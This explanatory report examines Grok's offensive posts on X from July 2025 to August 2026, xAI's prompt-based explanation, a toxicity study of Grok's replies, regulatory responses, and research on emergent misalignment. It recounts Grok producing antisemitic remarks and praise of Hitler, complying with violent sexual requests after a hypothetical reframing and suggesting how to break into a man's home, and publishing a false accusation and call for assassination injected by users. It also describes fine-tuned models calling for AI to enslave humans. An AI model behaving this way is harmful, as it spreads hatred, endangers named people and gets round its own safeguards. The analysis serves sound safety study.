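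The posts that made news in the United States began around 8 a.m. Pacific time. A troll account on X, with a stolen photograph and a name chosen to sound Jewish, Cindy Steinberg, had celebrated the deaths of children in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas. In one widely seen thread, Grok claimed that a woman in a screenshot was the account's owner. NPR found a 2021 TikTok video that appeared to be the source of the screenshot, and the woman seems to have had no connection with the account. Grok then added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." The phrase is a far-right meme implying that Jews are to blame when something bad happens. When users asked what it meant, Grok said that Steinberg was an Ashkenazi Jewish name and produced a series of antisemitic stereotypes.

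Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, drew attention to these replies. Under Torba's post, a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with "this problem", and Grok gave the answer naming Hitler quoted at the start of this report. When asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

Other users joined in to see what they could make Grok write. Neo-Nazi accounts got it to recommend a second Holocaust. Some users asked for violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a liberal activist in Minnesota. Grok refused at first but complied after they presented the request as hypothetical. It then suggested how someone might break into Stancil's home. Stancil reported seeing hundreds of posts about himself.

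Grok also took up the name "MechaHitler", which refers to a robot Hitler in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. A user had introduced the name. Mowshowitz calls it a stretch, "but only a bit", to say that Grok proclaimed itself MechaHitler.

Grok wrote this way only some of the time and to some users. It praised Hitler when baited, then called him a genocidal monster when someone followed up. It still blamed Trump for weakening the National Weather Service. Users could try as often as they liked and share only the worst results. If each attempt had a 1% chance of producing praise of Hitler, 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one example. The screenshots therefore show that Grok could write such things, but not how often it did. Mowshowitz adds that posts to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show the model's full input. Even so, Grok's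 neutral replies the day before suggest that something had made it much easier to provoke.

At 3:13 p.m., just over 16 hours after the update, xAI stopped Grok from posting text on X. Grok replied with images for a while, until xAI disabled those too. xAI also deleted many of the posts and removed the "politically incorrect" line from the public prompt. Any earlier filter had failed to block hundreds of obscene and antisemitic replies. That evening, the Grok account posted that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which describes an output filter.

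### xAI's explanation

On 9 July, Musk gave his explanation, writing that "Grok was too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please and be manipulated. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI published a longer explanation overnight on 11–12 July and apologized for "the horrific behavior that many experienced".

According to xAI, the 7 July update changed code "upstream" of the Grok account, meaning code that prepares the model's input. xAI said this accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's current ones. The old instructions described Grok as "maximally based", internet slang for saying what one thinks regardless of who objects. They directed it to mention any news or backstory related to a post, avoid stating the obvious, and be very sceptical of mainstream authority. They also included style rules, such as giving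 no links and replying in the user's language.

xAI's staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. To find the cause, they ran what engineers call ablations: they took instructions out and checked whether the behaviour went away. xAI says this led them to three lines. One said that Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", and not to repeat information already in the post.

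xAI then deleted the whole set of old instructions, replayed the threads that had set Grok off, and added monitoring and checks before release. Its statement does not give the number of replies tested, the share that were hateful with and without each line, or the model used.

Outsiders could not have found the cause themselves. The programmer Willison searched the history of the prompts that xAI had published since May and found that the line about not fearing to offend had never been in them (*Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, 2025). xAI updated the published copies by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live.

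### What each line does in a hostile thread

When a user tags Grok into an argument, the model reads its instructions and the earlier posts as one text.

Post-training makes a chatbot likely to open its answer to a hateful post with a refusal or a correction. The line about not being afraid to offend makes such an opening less likely, because a character who "tells it like it is" would not begin that way. Experiments by Qi and colleagues suggest that once a reply has started differently, safety training may do little to keep the rest of it from being hateful. The line also names the politically correct as the people who might be offended. On the web, people who boast of offending the politically correct often go on to disparage minorities, so a model trained on web text has probably learned to produce the second after the first.

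The instruction to reflect a post's tone tells an assistant to continue in the style of the text before it, as a base model does anyway. Its replies are then polite or insulting depending on the thread, which would explain why Grok attacked both sides of Polish politics. xAI found that the instruction led Grok to follow earlier posts instead of "responding responsibly", and to reinforce "any hate speech in the same X thread".

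The instruction to reply like a human pushes Grok away from the assistant persona, in which post-training has taught the model to be careful. The nearest examples of human writing for it to imitate are the posts in the thread. "Keep it engaging" adds a goal that competes with restraint, and xAI concluded that Grok had in some cases set aside its "core values" to make a response engaging. These instructions tuned Grok for engagement without further training.

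The ban on repeating information may also have contributed to the offensive posts, though xAI does not discuss it separately. If Grok could not restate a post, it had to add something, and in a thread that only hinted at a claim about Jews, the obvious addition was to state the claim outright. Before xAI published its explanation, Mowshowitz suggested a similar mechanism, in which Grok learned from people who imply things they know they should not say, and then stated the implications.

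Grok's own replies made the problem worse because each one became part of the thread. The next time someone tagged Grok there, the model processed its earlier antisemitic post as an example of how Grok writes. 80,000 Hours suggests that the effect may also have spread between threads. Grok can search X for live posts, and by the afternoon many of those about Grok were screenshots of its praise for Hitler. xAI has not confirmed that Grok found and used them.

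### The "politically incorrect" line

Early news reports mostly blamed the line in the public prompt about "politically incorrect" claims. xAI's explanation does not mention it.

| Instruction | Source | When it applied to Grok on X | Did xAI blame it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make "politically incorrect" claims if well substantiated | Public prompt | 6 or 7 July to 8 July; restored by 15 July | No |
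| Be "maximally based" and truth-seeking | Old instructions | 11 p.m. on 7 July to 3:13 p.m. on 8 July | No |
| Do not fear offending the politically correct | Old instructions | The same 16 hours | Yes |
| Reflect the post's tone, context and language | Old instructions | The same 16 hours | Yes |
| Reply like a human, keep it engaging, do not repeat the post | Old instructions | The same 16 hours | Yes |

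xAI brought the line back within days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found it in the prompts that xAI revised after the incident, now with a demand for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The New York Times dated its return to 15 July. xAI keeps separate prompt files for different versions of Grok, which may account for the difference.

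xAI presumably trusted its own tests, because it restored this line a week later and would hardly have done so if it believed the line had made Grok praise Hitler. The timing also supports xAI's account. The line was in place for at least a day before the old instructions came back, and in that time Grok's answers were partisan and sometimes antisemitic, but there are no reports of it praising Hitler.

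The line may still have contributed. For most of the 16 hours, Grok's prompt included both the old instructions and the new public prompt. The instruction to make politically incorrect claims and the instruction not to fear the politically correct could have had a stronger effect together than either had alone. xAI could have ruled this out by also removing the public line in its tests, but it did not say in its statement whether it had.

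According to Walls, xAI also removed the warnings about X posts that weekend, a change that looks more important in hindsight because an accident soon afterward made Grok imitate those posts. Under the revised prompt, Grok is to assume that viewpoints from "media and X users" are biased, whereas the early July version mentioned only the media.

### Was the model at fault?

xAI wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". In a narrow sense, the evidence supports this. The posts became much worse within hours of an update that, by xAI's account, did not touch the model. xAI also says that no other service using its models was affected, and Mowshowitz had reports that people who used Grok privately saw nothing of the kind.

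But those reports would also make sense if Grok on X was running a different model. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected a "soft launch" of Grok 4, which Musk presented on the evening of 9 July. In *Grok's Nazi tirade sparks debate*, Ringer told Harwell and Tiku that it was impossible to be sure because xAI had said so little. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read explains that Walls suspected the same. Shortly before the worst posts, Grok had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. After its official release, Grok 4 turned out to look up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Walls took both as signs of a model that identified with Musk.

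A new model would explain Musk's announcement on 4 July and the change in Grok's answers over the weekend. It would not explain why the answers got so much worse on the Monday night, unless the old instructions affected the new model more strongly than the one xAI had written them for. Czopek reports that Grok 3 produced the posts. xAI did not name a version in its explanation.

Musk's theory that Grok was too compliant partly matches xAI's explanation, since an instruction to reflect users' posts makes a chatbot compliant. The theory fits the fantasies about Stancil, which took users effort to elicit, and the answer naming Hitler, which followed a leading question. It does not fit the antisemitic remark about Steinberg's surname, which Grok volunteered when a user asked who a woman was. Engadget also reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. Nate Persily, a law professor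 at Stanford, told Harwell and Tiku that tricking a chatbot into saying terrible things is less interesting "unless it's indicative of how the model is normally performing". He said it was hard to tell what normal performance was for Grok.

Several critics doubted that a prompt alone could have caused the posts. Read argues that editing a prompt generally cannot change a chatbot's personality so completely, and suspects that new training data played a part. On 9 July, before xAI had revealed the other instructions, Mowshowitz wrote that he was "very confident" the line about politically incorrect claims would not have had a similar effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, though he did not test this. He considered it likely that xAI had fine-tuned Grok on right-wing posts, and raised the possibility of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave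 badly in general.

Other experts found it more plausible that a prompt had caused the posts. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". Patrick Hall of George Washington University was not surprised by the posts. He told NPR that models first learn from unfiltered online text and do not precisely understand their instructions. Hall thought the new instructions had encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material it had already learned.

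xAI's ablations cannot settle the matter. If the hateful replies stop when engineers remove a line, that line was necessary for this model in these threads. The test does not establish that the line would have the same effect on another model. For that, someone would have to give the same instructions and the same threads to an earlier Grok and to other companies' chatbots. If they all praised Hitler, the instructions would be enough to explain the posts. If only the July version of Grok did, its training would be part of the cause. There seems to be no published test of this kind, although xAI has released the text of the instructions and anyone could try them on other models.

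The closest thing to a reproduction is a New York Times test of Grok's political opinions, which did not measure hate. The newspaper put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarises the results. By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

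The newspaper also asked which political side had been more violent since 2016. Grok had earlier declined to answer without more data, but after the early July prompt change it named the left. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* attributes most of the changes to short prompt edits, which are quick and inexpensive.

The survey results support both sides of the dispute. Changing a few words in a prompt can reverse an answer on a contested question within days. But the same edits moved some answers in a direction xAI did not want, presumably because the model's training worked against them. An instruction's effect depends on the model, as Kini and colleagues also found with their instruction to avoid toxic text.

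The old instructions probably triggered the posts of 8 July, since nothing else explains the timing as well. But they cannot be the whole cause, because they did not mention Jews, Hitler or surnames. The meme about Jewish names must have come from the model's training or from the posts it was reading. The model's post-training was too weak to stop it from using that material, and any output filter failed to catch the result. The Hollywood exchange also suggests that Grok already tended to give antisemitic answers before the accident. According to 80,000 Hours, Musk announced a few hours after Grok returned that xAI was giving up on a fix through the system prompt, because several hours of trying had only produced a Grok that he considered too left-wing.

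### Grok 4 and its surname

Grok 4 was soon calling itself MechaHitler again, for a different reason. According to xAI's 15 July account, reproduced in Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so when a user asked "What is your surname?", it searched the internet. It found the viral posts and jokes about Grok calling itself MechaHitler and gave that name as its answer.

The question was innocent, and xAI had deleted the old instructions days before. But Grok's posts of 8 July had become a meme that appeared in search results, which are part of the model's context. Deleting the original posts could not prevent this, because other people's copies and comments were still online.

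A similar search led Grok 4 to Musk's opinions. If a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Read's example is a user who demanded a one-word answer on whether Grok supported Israel or Palestine. Many people suspected a hidden instruction to agree with Musk, but nobody found one, and Read thinks it at least as likely that the behavior came from training.

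xAI fixed both problems with more instructions. One says that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". Another says that third-party sources "cannot be trusted" on questions about Grok's identity, and that Grok should avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked". For the searches about Musk, it also promised "a fix to the underlying model", as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports. Here, at least, xAI accepted that the fault lay partly in the model.

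### Consequences

On 9 July, a Turkish court ordered a block on Grok over the insults to Erdoğan and told X to take down about 50 posts. NPR, citing Reuters, reports that Turkey blocked some access to Grok. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. In Poland, the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the government would ask the European Commission to investigate under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. He also said he was considering a national ban on X if the company did not cooperate.

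In the United States, hate speech is generally legal. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, told Harwell and Tiku that the posts about Stancil might still amount to cyberstalking, because they repeatedly targeted one person in a way that could make him afraid. Stancil considered suing. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, resigned on 9 July, a day after Grok had posted sexual remarks about her. She gave no sign that the two events were connected.

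The incident did not delay xAI's products. Musk presented Grok 4 on 9 July as planned, and said the next morning that Grok would be in Tesla cars "very soon". Grok arrived in the cars on 12 July, as xAI was apologising. It can talk to people there but cannot control the vehicle.

On 14 July, six days after the posts, xAI announced a Department of Defense contract worth up to $200 million (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received similar contracts. Senator Warren's office (2025) objected in September, citing Grok's misinformation, its antisemitic posts and its access to sensitive government data. According to 80,000 Hours, the department conceded that some of Grok's output was questionable but said the same was true of every AI system it used.

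xAI did lose a deal with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys products for the rest of the federal government, though not for long. Staff there had doubted the choice of Grok from the start, and one employee told Wired that their superiors' answer was "we gotta have Grok", according to The Independent. A week after the posts, the same superiors were still asking about progress. Then, just before the GSA was due to announce the partnership, staff received orders to take Grok out. Futurism's *Dampened Enthusiasm* notes that the official reason is unclear, and that the link to the antisemitic posts is what two employees believed.

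On 25 September, GSA (2025) announced an agreement with xAI after all. Federal agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents per agency, and FedScoop reports that the offer runs until March 2027. In the week of the posts, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had warned that if xAI faced so few consequences for releasing a harmful chatbot, other companies might skimp on basic safety checks too.

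## Grok's replies on X in bulk, and the offensive posts of 2026

Estimating how often Grok is offensive on an ordinary day requires a large sample of its posts. In February 2026, Migliarini and colleagues published such a sample, a dataset called @GrokSet. It contains 182,707 threads in which Grok took part between March and early October 2025, with 1,098,394 posts from about 241,000 accounts.

The threads are mainly about politics, and the most common topics include Nigerian elections, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. Users often asked Grok to settle an argument. One asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent and credible, and Grok picked Peter Obi. Migliarini and colleagues argue that Grok's answers carry authority because users see it as neutral.

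### One flag in 1,100 replies

The researchers ran Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, over all of Grok's replies. It flagged 366, or about 0.09%, which implies a total of roughly 400,000 replies.

The software gave each flagged reply a single label. If a reply scored above 0.9 out of 1 for general toxicity, the software tested it for severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks, in that order, and assigned the first label whose threshold it met. An identity attack is abuse aimed at a group, such as a race or religion.

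| Label | Score needed | Grok's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | 0.9 | 0 |
| Obscene | 0.6 | 150 |
| Threat | 0.9 | 0 |
| Insult | 0.9 | 63 |
| Identity attack | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.66 | 36 |
| Toxic, with no more specific label | 0.9 | 117 |
| All flagged replies | | 366 |

Three people then read all 366 to find out what had led to them. Few were unprompted. Users commonly asked Grok to adopt a persona. For instance, after someone posted condolences for the victims of heavy rain in Nepal, another user told Grok to translate the message with curse words, in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, and Grok did so.

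In the other pattern, Grok copied a user's hostile tone without being asked to. One user asked why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water, then swore at Grok and used a slur. Grok correctly explained that heat acts on the muscle proteins, but swore throughout. The paper gives no count of how many of the 366 replies fit each pattern.

Researchers knew that personas could make a chatbot more toxic before Grok began replying to the public on X. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues assigned characters to ChatGPT through its system prompt and found that its toxicity could rise as much as sixfold, depending on the character. @GrokSet adds that ordinary users also assign personas, in public posts and without access to the system prompt. Grok can also copy an angry user's tone without being assigned a persona. xAI blamed Grok's July posts on an instruction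 to reflect the tone of posts, but Grok had already called a user "dipshit" in March 2025, in a reply about a page that the Defense Department had taken down. Either a similar instruction was already in force, or the model copies tone without one.

Persona requests don't always get Grok to produce offensive replies. One user, who had just called Grok an "unsouled machine", asked how a cartoon heroine would handle "jewish subversion" in her kingdom. Grok described her bravery and her loyal friends, and said the phrase had no place in the story. Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok usually responded to trolling this way, with a joke or a change of subject.

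### What the count leaves out

The study period includes Grok's posts of 8 July 2025, but the table shows no threats or identity attacks. The study could have missed that day for several reasons.

xAI deleted many of the posts, and the researchers could only collect what was still online. They acknowledge this, and call their rate a conservative lower bound. They had also cut back their sampling. In most months they collected up to 300 conversations for every six hours, but in July and the first week of August they collected about 150 while they tested changes to their software. At that rate, the sixteen hours in which the old instructions were live would have yielded about 400 conversations. If one in a hundred of those contained a hateful reply, the sample would have held four, before any deletions.

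Some hateful replies could have been in the data without being flagged. Grok's remark about the surname Steinberg and its answer naming Hitler contain no swear words, slurs or threats, so a program that looks for abusive wording may well give both a low score. The researchers' two versions of Detoxify covered English and six other languages, including Turkish but not Polish, so the insults to Donald Tusk may never have been properly checked.

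The software tested for obscenity first and at a lower threshold, so it would have labeled a reply that was both obscene and racist as obscene. Some flagged replies could therefore have contained identity attacks even though none received that label. There were probably few, though, because people read all the flagged replies and described them as mostly obscene language and casual toxicity.

The July failure would have been hard to see in this figure even with a perfect classifier, because the figure is an average over seven months and the failure lasted less than a day. If each of the 400 conversations from those hours had contained one hateful reply, and Detoxify had caught every one, the overall rate would have risen from 0.09% to about 0.19%.

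Detoxify also counts as toxic some replies that may have offended nobody, such as a translation full of swear words made for a user who wanted one. The 0.09% is a poor measure of how often Grok was antisemitic, though a fair one of how often it used foul language in public threads in 2025.

### Whether provocation pays

Companies might make a chatbot provocative to get people talking. @GrokSet reports that Grok's posts drew an average of 2.6 replies, compared with 4.5 for people's posts. These averages exclude the opening post of each thread, which attracts far more attention than the rest.

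Busy threads can distort such averages, so Migliarini and colleagues also compared posts within the same thread, using this model:

log(replies + 1) = baseline + effect of being Grok + effect of the thread + random variation

The paper reports that Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts did. This comes from an estimated effect of −0.470, since exp(−0.470) is about 0.625. The same method gave a gap of 8.3% for likes.

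Part of the gap in replies probably comes from Grok's own replies. Grok answers people who tag it, so a post that tags Grok usually gets at least one reply, while Grok's answer doesn't automatically get any. On the model's log scale, the difference between one reply and none is log 2 − log 1, or 0.69, which is more than the whole effect. The researchers excluded opening posts but do not mention excluding Grok's own replies from the counts.

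They suggest that Grok's neutral tone discourages discussion, since strong emotion and group loyalty help posts to spread. This is possible, but they did not test it by comparing Grok's rude replies with its polite ones. A simpler explanation may be that a person who asks a factual question and gets an answer often has nothing to add. Grok did slightly better than people on one measure. Users quoted its posts (shared them with their own comment) 0.68 times on average, against 0.55 for people's posts.

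If a neutral tone does mean a chatbot gets fewer replies, a company that wants longer threads has a commercial reason to make the chatbot less neutral. @GrokSet can't show that xAI acted for this reason, or that doing so would have made threads longer. xAI's instruction to "keep it engaging" is better evidence of what the company wanted, although it is not an instruction to insult people.

### The "vulgar" posts of March 2026

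In early March 2026, X users began asking Grok for unrestrained, "vulgar" comments. Sky News examined the public replies and found profanities and racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism (Harris, 2026, *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*).

Other requests concerned football clubs. The 1989 crush at Hillsborough, a stadium in Sheffield, killed 97 Liverpool supporters. Police at first blamed the supporters, and their families campaigned for decades before new inquests returned a verdict of unlawful killing in 2016. Grok blamed the supporters for the disaster and insulted the city of Liverpool. According to Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, it also wrote vulgar comments about the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people, including eight Manchester United players. Further posts mocked the 2025 death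 of the Liverpool forward Diogo Jota.

The users had asked for vulgarity, but Grok may have added the cruellest content itself. An account with the branding of the Glasgow club Celtic told Grok to be vulgar about Celtic's rival, Rangers, and not to hold back. Grok blamed Rangers for the 1971 disaster at the club's stadium, Ibrox. The request, as Sky Sports describes it, did not mention the disaster. Grok probably drew on rival fans' taunts in its training text. The reports are less clear about whether the users who asked about Liverpool mentioned Hillsborough.

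Users got these replies with a plain request, without a persona or an angry thread. The 0.09% figure is also limited because it is a rate per reply, and most people who tag Grok want a fact checked. If hardly anyone asked for abuse in 2025, Grok could have complied nearly every time and still had a very low rate. The March posts might mean that Grok had become more likely to comply since October, or only that more people were asking. To tell these apart, someone would have to count the requests for abuse and how many of them Grok refused.

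Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X, and the British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". X opened an internal investigation, according to *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts'* (Vurley, 2026). Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* reported that X had taken some posts down by 9 March, but others were still visible. Sky Sports noticed that Grok no longer answered some requests for "vulgar" comments, which may mean that xAI had blocked certain terms. Such a block would have the same weakness as Scatter Lab's list of forbidden words for Lee Luda, because people can ask for abuse in other words.

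Wifredo Fernández, X's head of global government affairs, was due to appear before the House of Commons foreign affairs committee that day, at a hearing that also covered foreign influence campaigns. Carroll (2026), in *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*, reports that Fernández admitted to "some unacceptable responses". He said that X had acted on the posts under its policies and that its engineers were working to prevent a repeat. He did not explain the cause, and X does not seem to have published an explanation since, whereas xAI named the three lines it held responsible after the July 2025 incident.

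### The August posts

In August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk of a serious crime and called for his assassination. Users had triggered the posts through prompt injection, placing text where a chatbot will read and act on it. When asked about the posts, Grok blamed a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026).

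That explanation is plausible, though xAI does not appear to have confirmed it. The incident resembles Tay's "repeat after me" posts more than Grok's posts of July 2025, because users supplied the accusation and Grok published it. Post-training can only partly prevent this. The model has to read other people's text to be useful on X, and a false statement about a named person may contain nothing that a toxicity classifier would flag. An output filter that looked for accusations of crime or calls to kill someone would have been more likely to stop the posts.

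### What the British regulator can do

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, was already investigating X when the March posts appeared. It had opened the case on 12 January over Grok's sexualised images of real people. Under the Online Safety Act, it can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act's duties on illegal content apply to a chatbot's output only if users share it with one another or come across it through search. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time and doesn't search the web is outside those duties, however offensive its output is. Ofcom was therefore investigating X, where Grok's output spreads, and said it could not investigate xAI over the illegal images that people made with the separate Grok app.

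Ofcom also planned to test X and Grok directly. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulation, records that Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" in February. Its researchers would use their own accounts during February and March, the same weeks in which the "vulgar" requests spread.

In May, X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content more quickly. The commitments cover posts by anyone on X, and Ofcom said they were separate from the Grok case (Figueiredo, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*, 2026). X's first quarterly results, published on 14 October, showed that it had met its speed targets, but Ofcom was still concerned about how well X dealt with the illegal content itself (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

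On the same day, Ofcom narrowed the Grok case to X's duties on illegal content, and set aside the part about protecting children from pornography after X changed its age checks. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives no provisional decision. Ofcom promised a further update before the end of the year, but none had appeared by the start of December.

The case page does not mention the March posts. Sky Sports reported at the time that Ofcom was aware of them. But a false and obscene remark about the people who died at Hillsborough is not necessarily illegal, and the duties Ofcom is now examining cover only illegal content. If the posts were lawful, the pressure on X had to come from the clubs, the press and members of parliament.

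### Who answers for abuse that a user asked for

X has blamed users, at least for illegal images. In January 2026 its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, in a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In July, while several people were suing xAI over Grok's images, the company went further and sued one of the users who had made some, Masnick and Bode report in Techdirt.

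The same argument applies to text. Whoever asks for a vulgar post about Hillsborough means to hurt people, and Grok would not have written it without being asked. The user could also have typed the abuse themselves, and nobody blames the maker of a word processor for what people write with it. Some people upset by the posts were also angry with the users. The BBC report *Hillsborough survivors 'appalled' by Grok AI posts* quotes one speaker who criticises the person "sitting at home" who thought such an instruction was entertainment. The argument is stronger still for August, because users set out to make Grok publish something that xAI plainly did not want.

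The comparison with a word processor fails because Grok writes the text. A user who asks for something vulgar about a football club supplies a topic and a tone, and Grok generates the rest, which in March included a false claim about how 97 people died. xAI chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided which requests it would refuse.

Grok's answer on X appears immediately under its own name, before anyone at X has read it, and the families of the dead can see it. In a private chat, only the person who requested the answer would have seen it. Many users rely on Grok to settle disputes, so a false claim from its account may carry more weight than the same claim from an anonymous fan. Readers of the thread can see that someone requested the abuse, which ought to reduce its effect, but a screenshot of the reply can leave the request out.

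Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, has brought a High Court claim that tests whether xAI is liable for sexualised images that its users generate, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*. A victory for Asato would weaken the argument that only the user is responsible. It would not settle who is responsible for insults, because being vulgar about a football club is not an offence in itself, unlike making intimate images of a real person without consent.

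A user who asks for abuse is at fault for asking, but the company is also at fault if it could have foreseen the request and published the answer anyway. xAI's defense is weakest on whether it could have foreseen the requests. When Tay failed in 2016, Microsoft could at least say that few companies had tried anything similar. By March 2026, xAI had already seen users talk Grok into the fantasies about Will Stancil, and eight months earlier it had announced an output filter for hate speech. Users got past that filter with simple requests for Grok to be vulgar.

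## Experiments in which narrow training made models hateful

Companies usually fine-tune a language model to change one thing about it, such as its manner or its knowledge of a product, but sometimes much else changes too. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, to write computer code with security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, models trained this way called Hitler a "misunderstood genius", Fortune (2025) reported. This was the first report of emergent misalignment, which Mowshowitz later raised as a possible cause of Grok's antisemitic posts.

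### Insecure code

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed vulnerability. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the publisher's notice on the study. It also gave bad answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The models' answers included a suggestion to take a "large dose of sleeping pills" as a cure for boredom and a claim that AI should enslave humans. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, showed the effect too.

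Training on secure code did not have this effect. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that training on insecure code did not have it either when the user had openly requested such code for educational purposes. Insecure code was therefore not enough by itself to cause the effect. The model seems to have learned from what each answer implied about its author, since a programmer who hides a security flaw from someone asking for help is either careless or malicious.

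A toy calculation shows why the request matters. Suppose the model is a mixture of characters, each with a weight w:

P(reply | context) = w₁ · P₁(reply | context) + w₂ · P₂(reply | context)

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model starts as a mix of two characters, a helpful assistant with a weight of 99% and a malicious one with a weight of 1%. When a user asks for ordinary code, the assistant leaves a security flaw 2% of the time and the malicious character does so 50% of the time. Each training example with such a flaw multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50/2, or 25, so two examples move them from 1:99 to about 6:1. If the user asks for insecure code to show to a class, both characters supply it equally often, so the odds don't change. Real training adjusts a model in small steps over thousands of examples, but the direction is the same. The malicious character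 also admires Hitler, so the model becomes more likely to praise him as well as to write insecure code.

### Persona features and persona vectors

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They first reproduced the effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with wrong answers. When they asked a model fine-tuned on the wrong car advice for ten quick ways to make money, the first item on its list was robbing a bank. Training on correct answers did not have this effect.

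To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into patterns called features, 2.1 million in this case. They measured how active each feature was while the model answered 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then strengthened these features in the original GPT-4o and weakened them in the misaligned models. Ten of the features had the strongest effect on bad behaviour.

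The strongest of the ten features is most active in web text that quotes toxic speech by morally dubious characters. It is also active on messages in which users try to get around a chatbot's rules by giving it a persona. When the researchers increased the activation of this "toxic persona" feature, the original GPT-4o answered like a comically evil villain. Decreasing it suppressed the fine-tuned models' bad answers. Six of the other nine features concern sarcasm or something close to it, such as scathing reviews. This suggests a risk for products with an edgy persona, although Wang and colleagues trained their models on bad advice and bad code, not on jokes.

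*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Raising a single feature made well-behaved models give bad answers up to 62% of the time, and lowering one brought misaligned models nearly back to their original rate of bad answers. The researchers searched a million web documents for the text most related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the model learns the bad character in its initial training, before fine-tuning.

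Researchers at Anthropic started from the trait instead. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues prompted a model to display a trait and then to suppress it, and recorded its internal activity both times. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists the three traits they studied: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

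v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activity while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this can correct unwanted character changes after fine-tuning. The vectors also help predict such changes. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), the further fine-tuning moved a model along a vector, the more the model showed the trait. Chen and colleagues proposed checking data against the vectors before training to flag suspicious datasets. They also found that training on maths problems with invalid solutions made a model more "evil", even though the solutions contained nothing hateful.

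*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* tested why a model changes its whole character when it could just learn to write bad code. Models can learn the narrow task alone, but the general solution, a shift towards a bad character, is more stable and more efficient. That one shift makes every bad answer in the training set more likely at once. To learn only the narrow habit, the model must also learn where that habit doesn't apply, and nothing in the training data rewards it for doing so. Experts surveyed before the results were known failed to predict them.

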